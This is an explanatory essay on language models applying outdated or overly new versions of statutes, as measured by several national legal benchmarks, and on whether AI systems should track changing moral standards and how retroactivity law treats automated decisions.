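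A model can know that the law has changed and still fail to use that knowledge in a case. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed nine models individual provisions and asked whether each came from China's Civil Code or from an earlier statute. The models got 88% to 100% right, where guessing would get 50%. They also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 multiple-choice questions about when the Code applies to earlier events. But when given the facts of real disputes that fell under the earlier statutes, the same models mostly cited the Code.

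Supplying newer text can fix the first two problems, but it can make the third worse because the model is then given the wrong version.

### Law that changed after training

LawShift, a 2025 benchmark by Han and colleagues, is a standard set of questions that tests whether models change their predicted judgments after a legislature revises a statute. According to *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), models tested on LawShift often fail to adjust properly.

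Prior and colleagues tested this with 115 questions about German provisions that changed after 1 November 2024, using two models with earlier training cutoffs, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each question, like the one about the tenant's email, has different answers under the old and new versions of the law. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases and Claude in 24%, but neither model gave any answer with fully correct legal reasoning.

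Even the 40% is less impressive than it looks, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. A model that correctly applies the old law will do worse than guessing, for the same reason that an accurate system gets most of the changed cases wrong after a reform.

But the experiment may exaggerate Claude's failure. The researchers told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but provided no texts in this part of the test. Claude declined 22 times, which was arguably the correct response, while ChatGPT-5.1 never declined.

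The largest fall in accuracy comes from Ukraine, but outdated law explains only part of it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, trained a simple word-counting program on 5,000 court decisions from 2008 to 2013. Its accuracy at predicting outcomes fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 86.5% on other cases from those years to 58.6% on cases from 2022 to 2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion.

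Ovcharov trained a program of the same kind on wartime decisions, and it got 69.3% of wartime cases right. The old training data therefore account for about 10.7 points of the fall in accuracy, and the greater difficulty of wartime cases accounts for the other 17.2.

Two language models also did worse on wartime cases, although Ovcharov had not trained them on decisions from any one period. On a sample of 504 decisions, Nemotron Super 3's accuracy fell from 90.5% before the war to 61.3% after the invasion, and Qwen3 235B's fell from 88.1% to 66.1%. Some of the drop may come from gaps in their knowledge of wartime law, but much of it could be because the wartime cases were harder.

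In the larger follow-up study, Ovcharov found that a model trained on wartime decisions did about as well on pre-war cases as one trained on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov attributes this to new judgments still citing plenty of old law, whereas old judgments could not cite later law. General-purpose models trained on the three periods in chronological order gained 16.5 to 19 points on wartime cases and lost nothing on pre-war ones. Training in reverse order lowered their scores on wartime cases by 12 to 14 points.

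The Ukrainian models only had to predict who won, and did not have to identify which version of a statute applied. Their results therefore don't show that a model with recent training can handle old cases as well.

### New law applied to old facts

China's Civil Code replaced several statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law, on 1 January 2021. For years afterwards, courts applied the old statutes to many disputes about earlier events. Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old statutes and half under the Code. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, withheld the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. To limit costs, they tested the models on four random samples of 100 cases of each kind.

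A model's score for a case is

score = provisions on which model and court agree, including the version ÷ provisions that either of them chose

If the court applied three provisions of the old Contract Law, and the model lists two of them but gives the Code's version of the third, the model scores two thirds. Listing irrelevant provisions also lowers the score.

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the Code and below 0.25 on cases under the old statutes. Citing the Code where an old statute applied accounted for 69% to 94% of errors, depending on the model, and the reverse mistake for at most 14%.

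Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help. GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases rose from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.03 at every setting. A short hint worked better. It told the model to consider when events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, but not which version to choose. With this hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from at most 0.15 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4 at high effort rose to 0.416. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 0.1, and a fuller hint that explained the rules raised it to about 0.15.

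The researchers also measured how certain four of the models were about the next word when they discussed which version applied. The hints made them more accurate and less certain. This fits the idea that the models normally settle on the new law too quickly, although greater uncertainty does not prove that they weighed the alternatives.

Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that made a model favour old law in every case would also have raised its score on these, but would have made it less accurate on cases under the Code. Anyone using such a hint would need to test it on both kinds of case.

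Jung and colleagues found a similar bias in Korea with a different task. They gave models a summary of a judgment and a description of how the law had changed, then asked them which of four combinations of offence and trial dates would lead to the same result. Guessing would get 25% of the 100 questions right.

| Model | Old norm governs | New norm governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5% | 60% |
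| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |

The questions described the change, so ignorance of it cannot explain the failures. Scores far below the 25% expected from guessing suggest that the models consistently picked the wrong combination.

More reasoning helped here, though GPT-5's highest reasoning setting brought no further gain on the old-norm questions. The description of the change may have worked like the hint in the Chinese study, where reasoning models also improved most once the hint had drawn their attention to dates. The Korean result is limited evidence about amended statutes, because only eight of the 100 questions concern them. The rest concern laws the Constitutional Court struck down and precedents the Supreme Court abandoned.

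Both kinds of error would occur if a model applied one version of a law regardless of the date of the facts. That version would be too old if the law changed after training, and might be too new for an old case if the law changed long before training ended. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it accounts for the German, Chinese and Korean results.

### One question, three answers

One of the German test questions concerns an auditor who approves a company's accounts on 10 March 2020 after negligently overlooking serious errors in them. The company later loses €1.2 million as a result. In March 2020, the German Commercial Code capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million for a company of this kind. The current version caps it at €1.5 million. Suppose the company asks a language model in 2026 how much it can recover.

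If the model answers from memory, it might give €1 million or €1.2 million, since its training data probably contain both caps. Even the right answer could be luck, because a model that always gives the old cap would also wrongly apply it to an audit approved last month.

Now suppose that a search tool gives the model the current text of the Code, which sets the cap at €1.5 million. Because the loss is below this cap, the model answers that the company can recover all €1.2 million. This is €200,000 too much. The mistake is hard to spot because the model cites the correct section and describes its current wording accurately.

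With dated retrieval, a program finds the date in the question, 10 March 2020, and discards every version that was not in force that day. The model then receives the text with the €1 million cap and correctly answers €1 million.

The last method depends on picking the right date. Suppose the question also says that the company suffered its loss after the cap had gone up. The reference answer uses the law in force when the auditor breached his duty, so a program that picked the date of the loss would retrieve the wrong cap. Huang and colleagues make this objection to date-filtered search in general, because someone must first answer two legal questions that a date filter cannot: which event matters, and whether an exception extends the new law to earlier events.

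### How much retrieval repairs

Prior and colleagues compared two forms of dated retrieval against answering from memory and against ordinary web search. In both forms, the model first names the statute it thinks applies. One form then searches for the six passages closest in meaning to the question. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it pick sections. The results table gives the percentage of answers with the right outcome, for the 115 questions where the new law applies and for 113 questions where an older version does.

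| Method | New law: ChatGPT-5.1 | New law: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Old law: ChatGPT-5.2 | Old law: Claude Opus 4.5 | Old law: DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40% | 24% | 50% | 35% | 37% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% | 47% | 64% | 40% |
| Dated text, closest passages | 83% | 87% | 73% | 79% | 50% |
| Dated text, table of contents | 83% | 83% | 73% | 81% | 44% |

Retrieval filtered by date corrected most of the errors on new law. It also helped with old law, but much less for DeepSeek V3.2 than for the other two models. The two search methods performed about equally well on the new-law questions, so the date filter probably matters more than the search method. In a smaller test without the filter, accuracy fell substantially.

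A model can reach the right outcome through flawed reasoning. With dated text, only about half the answers on new law had fully correct reasoning, and about a quarter did not get full marks for applying the right version of the law. On 84 harder questions that combined several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 79% of the time with the table of contents, but only 37% of its answers had fully correct reasoning.

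Web search was less reliable. It helped both Claude models considerably, but ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse on old law with search than from memory. Search scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for facts from after October 2014 than for earlier ones, as one would expect if search engines mostly return current versions of statutes. The researchers found no significant difference between earlier and later facts with memory or dated retrieval, and call their evidence for a bias towards new law mixed. This does not contradict the Chinese result, because they compared older and newer questions about old law, not old law with new law.

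Retrieval also fails if the model does not use it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models a tool for searching Thai law as it stood on the date of each case. Twenty-seven scored higher with the tool than from memory, and six scored lower. Four of those six never searched.

### Why most legal benchmarks cannot detect the error

*NitiBench+* also measures how quickly the law behind court decisions changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of Thai courts, the earliest from 1935, against the statutes in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, the court cited at least one provision that the legislature had since amended or repealed.

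| Court | Decisions citing law that has since changed |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 23.3% |

These figures overstate how often an amendment would matter. A decision that cites ten provisions counts as changed if one of them has been reworded, and many amendments alter only the phrasing. One amendment replaced "the man" and "the woman" with a neutral term in the rule that divorcing spouses share their property equally, and the answer in the test case stayed the same. But a small edit can also change the result. A 1999 amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with one to only one of those sections, so some good-faith buyers lost their protection.

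A benchmark can test whether a model applies the law of a given date only if it records the date of each case and the version of the statute behind each correct answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, at least some of the correct answers cite statutes, but only ten give a date for every question and only nine record the version. Without this information, a researcher who builds questions from old judgments may penalize a model for following current law, or give it credit for using the wrong version of a statute.

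Most of the 53 tests do not seem to grade a model on which version of a law it applied. The paper says that none of them do, which is too strong, because its list includes the German and Chinese tests. The German graders scored whether each answer applied the right version, and the Chinese score counts a provision as correct only if the version is correct too.

A benchmark that checks only whether a model cites the right section can miss that the model applied the wrong version of it. In 2014 the Thai Supreme Court held that a woman could not claim her dead sister's old-age payment, because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applies the current text to her case would award her the money while citing the same section as the court.

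Benchmarks also go out of date. An earlier Thai benchmark by Akarajaradwong and two of his co-authors was based on the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the citations in its main part no longer matched the law. The team had avoided this problem in the tax questions by using only rulings that agreed with the current tax code, which left them with 50.

### How often the wrong version changes the result

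The new Thai benchmark has 1,670 cases. Each includes the provisions the court relied on, both as they stood on the day of the decision and as they stand now. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) one version or the other. Three language models then graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the rules of the Thai bar examination.

With the current text, scores fell by 0.25 points on cases whose provisions the legislature had amended and by 0.79 on cases where it had repealed one. Where nothing had changed, scores differed by only 0.01. The models had no text for the repealed provisions, so the larger drop is partly an effect of leaving law out.

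In 428 of the 759 amended cases, the amendment had changed the rule that decided the question, and the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points. In the other 331, the amendment had changed only the wording, and the current text did not affect scores.

The historical text affected verdicts less than these scores might suggest. In cases involving amended law, models agreed with the court 57.6% of the time with the current text and 59.2% with the historical text. In cases involving repealed law, agreement rose from 53.9% to 58.4%. The historical text mostly improved the reasoning behind verdicts that the models would have reached anyway.

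The German results look far worse because Prior and colleagues kept only questions in which the two versions of the law lead to different outcomes. The same model could produce both the German and Thai results, since the German study measured how often a model fails when the version decides the case, while the Thai figures come closer to measuring how much the version matters across a court's work.

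Searching historical law instead of current law recovered only part of the loss. When the 13 models had to find the provisions themselves, searching historical law raised scores by 0.11 on cases involving amended law and 0.47 on those involving repealed law. The historical index returned the provisions the court applied only 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the current index.

### Newer models and real cases

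Providers have already released newer versions of most of the commercial models in these tests. The German study used ChatGPT-5.1 and 5.2 and Claude models up to Opus 4.5; the Chinese study used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; and the Korean study used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. By November 2026, the *NitiBench+* leaderboard included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol.

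The leaderboard offers some evidence that newer models do better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory and 7.78 with the search tool. Its score from memory was higher than any open-weight model's score with the tool. In the full benchmark, 71% of cases involve at least one provision that has since changed, and the leaderboard's 500 cases reflect the same mix. A model that knew only current Thai law would therefore probably have struggled to score this well.

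But the leaderboard does not compare current text with historical text, so it cannot show how often these models apply the wrong version. Some of the court decisions may also have been in the models' training data. The Chinese results suggest that a generally stronger model will not necessarily handle dates better. When models were given no hints, their scores on well-known tests of scientific, academic and coding ability had almost no relation to their scores on old-law cases.

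The test questions are also tidier than real disputes. A language model wrote the German questions, and legal experts accepted only 312 of 697. Each question states the date that determines which law applies. The Chinese and Thai cases come from real judgments, but the models received facts that a court had already established. A client's file, by contrast, may contain a contract, two amendments, missed payments and a termination letter, all from different years, with no indication of which date determines the applicable law.

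None of these tests involves a lawyer or official who checks the model's answer before relying on it, so they do not measure how many errors such a check would miss. A careful lawyer who looked up the provision in a database of current law would catch the outdated answer about the tenant's letter, but the wrong answer about the auditor's cap would appear correct.

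## Should an AI system follow changes in moral standards?

A lawyer can check a language model's answer about an auditor's liability by looking up which version of the Commercial Code was in force in March 2020, but no record shows the day a moral standard changed. Suppose the law lets an adoption agency choose its own criteria, and in 1995 the agency builds a program to rank applicants. The program deducts ten points from unmarried couples, as most of the agency's social workers would have done at the time. Thirty years later, most of its social workers think the deduction is unfair, but some still defend it, and in that time the agency has received no signal to remove it.

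A statute has a text, an author and a starting date, so Australia's old benefits rule, for example, became wrong on a known date, 8 April 2022. The change of opinion about unmarried parents has none of these. A professional body can sometimes supply them, as the American kidney task force did when it rejected the race factor, but that usually takes years of argument, and the agency has to keep ranking applicants in the meantime.

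Law and morality also change each other. Hopster and Maas (2023) argue in *The technology triad* that values, law and technology evolve together. One of their examples is the EU's data protection regulation, which changed how people thought about privacy after digital markets had put it under pressure. A new statute can therefore be a sign of moral change, a cause of it, or both. The operator has to follow the statute where it settles a question. Moral standards matter most where the law leaves the decision open, such as in an agency's choice of criteria or in what a chatbot tells someone who asks whether it is wrong to put a parent in a care home.

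### The value lock-in argument

Some researchers worry that AI systems will slow moral change down as well as lag behind it. Value lock-in is the entrenchment of one period's moral views because widely used AI systems keep repeating them. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems learn the moral views of the period that produced their training data.
2. Those views contain errors.
3. People adopt views from the systems they use.
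4. So the errors last longer than they would have without the systems.

Models trained only on old text are the clearest evidence that AI systems absorb the views of a period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models built from Polish text published before 1918. When the researchers entered a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated demographic analysis and invented contradictory population figures. When given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The test used one sample of each kind and a prompt that named the topic, so it shows that a user can draw out the prejudice, but not how often it would appear unprompted.

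Current commercial models reflect their time less directly. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, points out that the written record is a biased sample of how people behaved. Developers then further adjust the models trained on that record. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with those Americans, most models gave more weight to care and fairness than to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each company's larger models were further from the human average than its smaller ones. The views at risk of lock-in are therefore those of the people who wrote the text and shaped the training, rather than the average views of 2025.

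Testing whether today's moral views contain errors is hard, because the tester would have to know already what the errors are. The usual argument that they do is that earlier periods accepted practices that later ones condemned, most obviously slavery, so it would be surprising if ours were the exception. This is persuasive, but it doesn't identify which current views are mistaken, and it assumes some standard by which a view can be an error. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, contrasts the belief that ethics has a final answer with her own view that it "cannot but remain a work in progress". Both positions give a reason not to freeze an AI system's morals at those of 1995, because either there is no final answer or there is no reason to think that people had found it by then.

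Experiments give fairly good evidence that models influence people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites several. Writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In debates where one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with basic personal information about its opponent beat human debaters 64.4% of the time. AI influence can also correct errors: short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

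But none of these experiments followed people's moral views over years, and all of them involved a system that produces arguments or prose. The adoption program only produces a ranking, so it can treat unmarried couples unfairly for decades without persuading anyone that they make worse parents. The lock-in argument therefore applies much better to chatbots than to scoring systems.

The conclusion, that errors last longer, has the weakest support. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show mathematically how it could happen. In their model, many users and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity. The adviser pools the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. The users take this for independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the adviser, so they count their own beliefs twice. If N is the number of users plus the adviser, λ₁ is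 how far the adviser trusts each user and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the adviser, the group is certain to settle on a false belief when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to sustain the loop, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. However, people may trust a pooled opinion less as the crowd grows, and the model leaves out fact-checking and other forces that could break it.

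Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. It fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of three model updates. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early evidence. Less variety also doesn't mean more error, since people may have started using the chatbot for different things.

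### Google DeepMind's model of assistants and values

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, published a model in July 2026 of what could happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant. They simulate 1,000 people and their assistants using three quantities:

- V, the values a person holds;
- M, the assistant's record of those values;
- E, the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions.

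Each is a list of 60 numbers, of which 40 stand for values shared across society and 20 for those of a local community. At every step the assistant updates its record, and the person's values shift:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + random exploration

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns, w is how fast the person learns from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its record. That record lags behind, so the assistant pulls the person towards values they used to hold. The paper calls α "alignment strength", an unusual use of the term.

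Suppose conditions drift at a constant speed v, and leave out social influence and exploration. Once everything moves at that speed, the assistant's record trails the person by v/λ, so it holds the person back by αv/λ at every step. To keep pace, the person has to learn enough to cover both the drift and this pull. That happens when

distance between V and E = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the paper's default values (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the person is 40 steps behind current conditions, compared with 20 without an assistant. Raising α, the strength of the assistant's influence, to 0.5 increases the lag with the assistant to 120 steps. Leaving α at 0.1 and raising λ, the rate at which the assistant updates its picture of the person, to 0.5 reduces it to 24. A strong influence therefore does much less harm if the assistant keeps that picture up to date.

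People in the model are slow to notice the problem. They use their assistant less when its record differs from their own values, but that difference is v/λ, however large α is. A person and their assistant can therefore fall behind together while the person still trusts it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

The paper also simulates a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People with weak assistants (α = 0.1) recover quickly, while those with strong ones (α = 0.5) stay badly adapted. In the basic model, this is a long delay rather than the lock-in the paper describes, because everyone eventually catches up if conditions stop changing. With the default learning speeds, the remaining distance eventually halves every 14 steps without an assistant, every 32 with a weak one and every 89 with a strong one. The steps have no defined length in real time.

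If institutions respond to public opinion, the delay also slows change in the conditions people are adapting to. An extension of the model represents this by moving E partly towards the population's average values. If institutions respond as fast as individuals learn, conditions change at half the speed set by outside forces when there are no assistants, a third of that speed with weak assistants and a seventh with strong ones.

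The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its pull on the person and learns faster whenever they are far from E. This works in the simulation because E is defined in the program. The adoption agency doesn't know what E is, because its staff disagree about the best way to treat unmarried couples. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real assistant would have to rely on indirect signals.

Other results depend heavily on the assumptions. The paper proves that a stronger pull always increases the total error under steady drift, but it assumes that the assistant pulls only towards the past and that E is where people ought to go. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish helpful from harmful change, and that attachment to older values might protect people if support for human rights declined. They also chose the parameter values instead of estimating them from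 real users. The model is useful for seeing how learning speed and influence interact, but it is not evidence that real assistants delay moral change.

### Training on nine centuries of text

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether an AI system could learn from history how moral views change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text, almost all of it in English, dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century, they further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model, to represent the people of that time. They used each model's answers to 5,104 questions to score it on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview.

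The project has three tasks. In "Follow", an AI system has to keep up with people's values as the centuries pass. In "Predict", it has to come close to the values of later centuries. In "Coevolve", the model standing in for humans also learns from the AI system's output, so the system can speed up or hold back moral change.

Qiu and colleagues compared retraining on each century's current preferences with two methods that project recent changes forward and train on the projection. These are the scores for direct preference optimisation, a common training method, when each round built on the previous century's model. Higher scores are better, but they can only be compared within a column.

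| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Simpler projection | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| More complex projection | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Forecasting changes in moral standards did not clearly work better than following them, and plain retraining scored slightly higher even on the prediction task. With another training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the more complex kind of projection did best on both Follow and Predict, but both kinds broke the model on Coevolve. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

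The project has two larger problems. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it was trained on any from the thirteenth century, so it represented people of that time imperfectly, and Qiu and colleagues report that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The scoring also assumes an answer to the moral question, because Predict and Coevolve reward closeness to later centuries. "Progress" therefore means whatever people came to believe next, although the project describes its approach as neutral about the direction of progress.

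Later work has made the first problem easier to avoid, because several groups have trained models from scratch on old text alone. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the largest, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. But Talkie is a single model of everything before 1930, whereas the tasks in *ProgressGym* need a separate model for each period.

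### Reasons not to follow moral opinion

The history of eugenics shows that moral opinion can get worse. From 1907, many American states passed laws allowing the forced sterilisation of people whom officials judged unfit. Prominent scientists and reformers supported these laws, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927. An AI system that followed educated opinion from 1900 to 1930 might well have begun recommending sterilisation, which it might not have done if it had kept the standards of 1900.

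Still, the feeling that moral standards are slipping is unreliable. The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people consistently think their contemporaries are less kind and honest than people used to be, although ratings of contemporaries have stayed fairly stable over time. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to chat with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict how the model would judge morally contested situations. Afterwards, the Talkie group had a less favourable view of the past than the GPT-5.5 group. An official who opposes an update because they believe morals are declining should therefore be cautious. But general kindness and honesty can hold steady while opinion on a particular question, such as sterilisation, becomes much worse.

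The majority's views can also be wrong even when they aren't getting worse, and the people who see the mistake usually start out as a minority. Delacroix makes this objection to systems that infer people's values from their behaviour, which would probably miss the significance of a single act of civil disobedience and so reinforce the status quo. An average can also suit nobody. In the DeepMind model, if the best values for two communities are +1 and −1, strong enough social pressure moves both communities close to 0.

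Updating also gives power to whoever writes the updates. If one vendor supplies 200 adoption agencies, a single decision by that vendor could change who is allowed to adopt at all of them. Tomašev and colleagues model a related case, in which a developer with fixed values influences two communities. Suppose the communities' own positions are +1 and −1, the developer's is 0, its pull is as strong as people's own learning, and the communities don't influence each other. They would then end up at +0.5 and −0.5, halfway to the developer's position. A developer that revised its values every few months could keep moving both communities.

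People need to know what standard they will face. A couple who wait a year to meet a published criterion can fairly complain if the agency replaces it in the meantime. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that very fast updating could make an assistant swing back and forth.

### Updating with reasons and a way back

These objections are stronger against careless updating than against updating itself. An agency that leaves its program alone still takes a moral position, the one most of its social workers held in 1995. That was a majority opinion too, and somebody had the power to write it into the program. The eugenics example also supports updating, since a program built in 1927 and never changed would have gone on recommending sterilisation long after opinion had turned against it.

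The agency could instead update slowly and on the record. Someone proposes in writing to drop the deduction and gives reasons, and those who want to keep it reply. Staff rerun last year's applications to see whose rank would change. The agency then publishes its decision with a starting date, keeps the old version of the program, and sets a date to reconsider it. The new standard then has a text, an author and a date, which the change in opinion lacked. If a later director wants to reverse the decision, she can check whether the recorded reasons still hold. The employer whose vendor chose a hiring model under an earlier discrimination policy had no such record.

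Anthropic and OpenAI already publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Tomašev and colleagues note that written principles make a model's values easier to audit and revise. For Collective Constitutional AI, researchers drew a model's principles from a public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests.

That only partly answers the worry about power, because the organisers of a deliberation still choose whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Reversing a change has limits too. If the agency drops a good criterion and restores it three years later, it cannot redo the placements it made in between.

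Delacroix instead wants decision-support systems to disturb people's moral routines regularly, because she fears that people who hand moral questions to machines will lose the ability to ask them. The adoption program could, for example, show staff each couple who missed out only because of the deduction, and ask them to justify it. The agency would then neither follow opinion automatically nor ignore it. Her fear rests largely on an analogy with muscles that waste away without exercise. Staff who see the same prompt every day may also learn to click past it, but the agency could at least use the prompts to count how often the old criterion decides a case.

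### Wrong decisions by people who could not have known better

If the agency drops the deduction in 2026, its staff may hesitate to call the refusals of 1998 wrong, because that sounds like accusing colleagues who acted in good faith. But the agency could have treated a couple unjustly even if no one deserves blame for it.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that some past societies are too remote for us to judge usefully, a view he called the "relativism of distance". Nobody today could really take up the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so there is little point in calling such a life right or wrong. Williams suggested that justice might be an exception even at that distance. An adoption agency in 1998 is not remote in his sense, because some of its staff still work there and part of the public still agrees with them.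 His argument therefore gives no reason to withhold judgment.

In a 2010 paper responding to Williams, Miranda Fricker argued that historical distance can limit how far we blame people without limiting our judgment that they acted wrongly. Her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives the example of Herbert Greenleaf in *The Talented Mr Ripley*, which is set in the 1950s. A young woman rightly suspects that Ripley has killed Greenleaf's son, and Greenleaf dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Fricker thinks that he wrongs her. But seeing this would have taken unusual moral insight for a man of his time, so we can be disappointed in him without fully blaming him.

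On this view, blame for the deduction depends on which ideas were circulating in 1995. If other agencies had already dropped similar criteria, the program's designers could have seen the problem by paying ordinary attention. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams warns against excusing people too quickly, since people often choose to remain ignorant. Unmarried couples could have explained what was wrong with the deduction if anyone had asked them.

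Greenleaf's misjudgment dates from the 1950s, but the program uses the 1995 standard to assess couples who apply today. Any excuse its designers had for building it does not excuse the current director for continuing to use it, because she has access to thirty years of argument that they did not have.

Suppose a social worker writes to the director in March 2026 that the deduction is unfair. If the letter reported a change in the law, the director could check the statute and know what to do. A letter about a moral change gives her an argument, which she may reasonably reject, but she can no longer plead ignorance. If she considers the argument and keeps the deduction for reasons she can state, her critics can say she is mistaken, but if she files the letter without considering it and lets the program run, she is to blame for ignoring the question, even if the deduction later proves defensible.

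The agency may still owe something to the couples it refused in 1998, even if nobody was to blame. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Unlike a bystander, the driver feels that he should do something to make up for it. The agency could likewise write to the couples to acknowledge that it treated them unfairly, without blaming the staff who handled their files.

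## Which law governs a system built before the law changed?

An adoption agency can decide for itself what it owes the couples it refused in 1998, but a court examining an automated decision must work out which year's law applied. Whether a new AI law, such as the EU's AI Act, covers a system already in use is a separate question, because a hiring program can be exempt from the Act and still make decisions that are unlawful under other laws.

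### The law in force for a decision

An organisation must follow the law that governs each decision, however old its software is. Legislatures seldom mention computers when they amend benefits rules, but the amendments still apply to automated decisions. Australia's 2022 amendment applied to payment cancellations from the day it took effect, although the penalty system dated from 2018.

Sometimes the older law still governs. Many statutes contain a transitional rule, which determines whether the new law covers facts, decisions or systems that predate it. In the earlier rent allowance example, the income limit rises from 20,000 to 22,000 on 1 July. Suppose a household with an income of 21,000 has claimed the allowance for May, and the housing office decides the claim on 15 July. The household gets the allowance if the transitional rule applies the new limit to decisions made from 1 July, but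 gets nothing for May if the rule applies it only to rent due from that date.

Under the first of these rules, a programmer introduces an error by replacing the old limit on 1 July, when the new one takes effect. The office needs both limits until it has decided every claim for an earlier month.

If the legislature says nothing about earlier cases, courts rely on presumptions. The leading American case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1994. Barbara Landgraf worked at a factory in Texas from September 1984 to January 1986, and a colleague repeatedly harassed her sexually, according to LexPlug's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*. The trial court accepted this but dismissed her claim because it did not think the harassment was severe enough to justify her resignation, as Casemine's *Presumption Against Retroactive Application of Civil Rights Statutes* explains.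 While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which let victims of such discrimination claim compensatory and punitive damages and ask for a jury. Landgraf argued that the Act should apply to her case.

The Court rejected her argument in two steps. It first asked whether Congress had clearly said that the Act covered earlier conduct, and found that it had not. It then asked whether applying the Act would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. Damages would have increased the employer's liability for events that ended in 1986, so the Court presumed that Congress had not intended the Act to apply to them. The harassment was already unlawful in 1986, but the Court considered the size of the liability important too. *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* notes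 that Congress had passed the Act to restore protections the Court had narrowed in 1989, but that this was not enough to make it apply to earlier conduct.

The presumption has limits. A new law can govern a court order about future conduct, and new rules of procedure often apply to cases already under way. In criminal law, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives an offender the benefit of a lighter penalty if the law sets one after the offence.

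### One refusal and three changes in the law

Consider again the woman whom a lender refused in September 2024 because its formula, built in March 2021, subtracted 15 points for her parental leave. Suppose she took that leave in 2022, and a court hears her claim in May 2027. The legislature has changed the law three times since her leave, without any transitional rules. If the court follows the approach in *Landgraf*, the likely results are:

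| Change in the law | In force from | Does it apply to her claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders may not count parental leave | January 2023 | Yes, because the lender refused her later |
| Refused applicants can claim damages | January 2026 | No, because it adds liability for a past refusal |
| Lenders must show the court their scoring formula | February 2027 | Probably, because it governs how the court hears the case |

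The court can therefore find the refusal unlawful but cannot award the new damages. It might instead order the lender to reconsider her application without the deduction, and she would then pass. The date the lender built the formula does not affect any of these answers.

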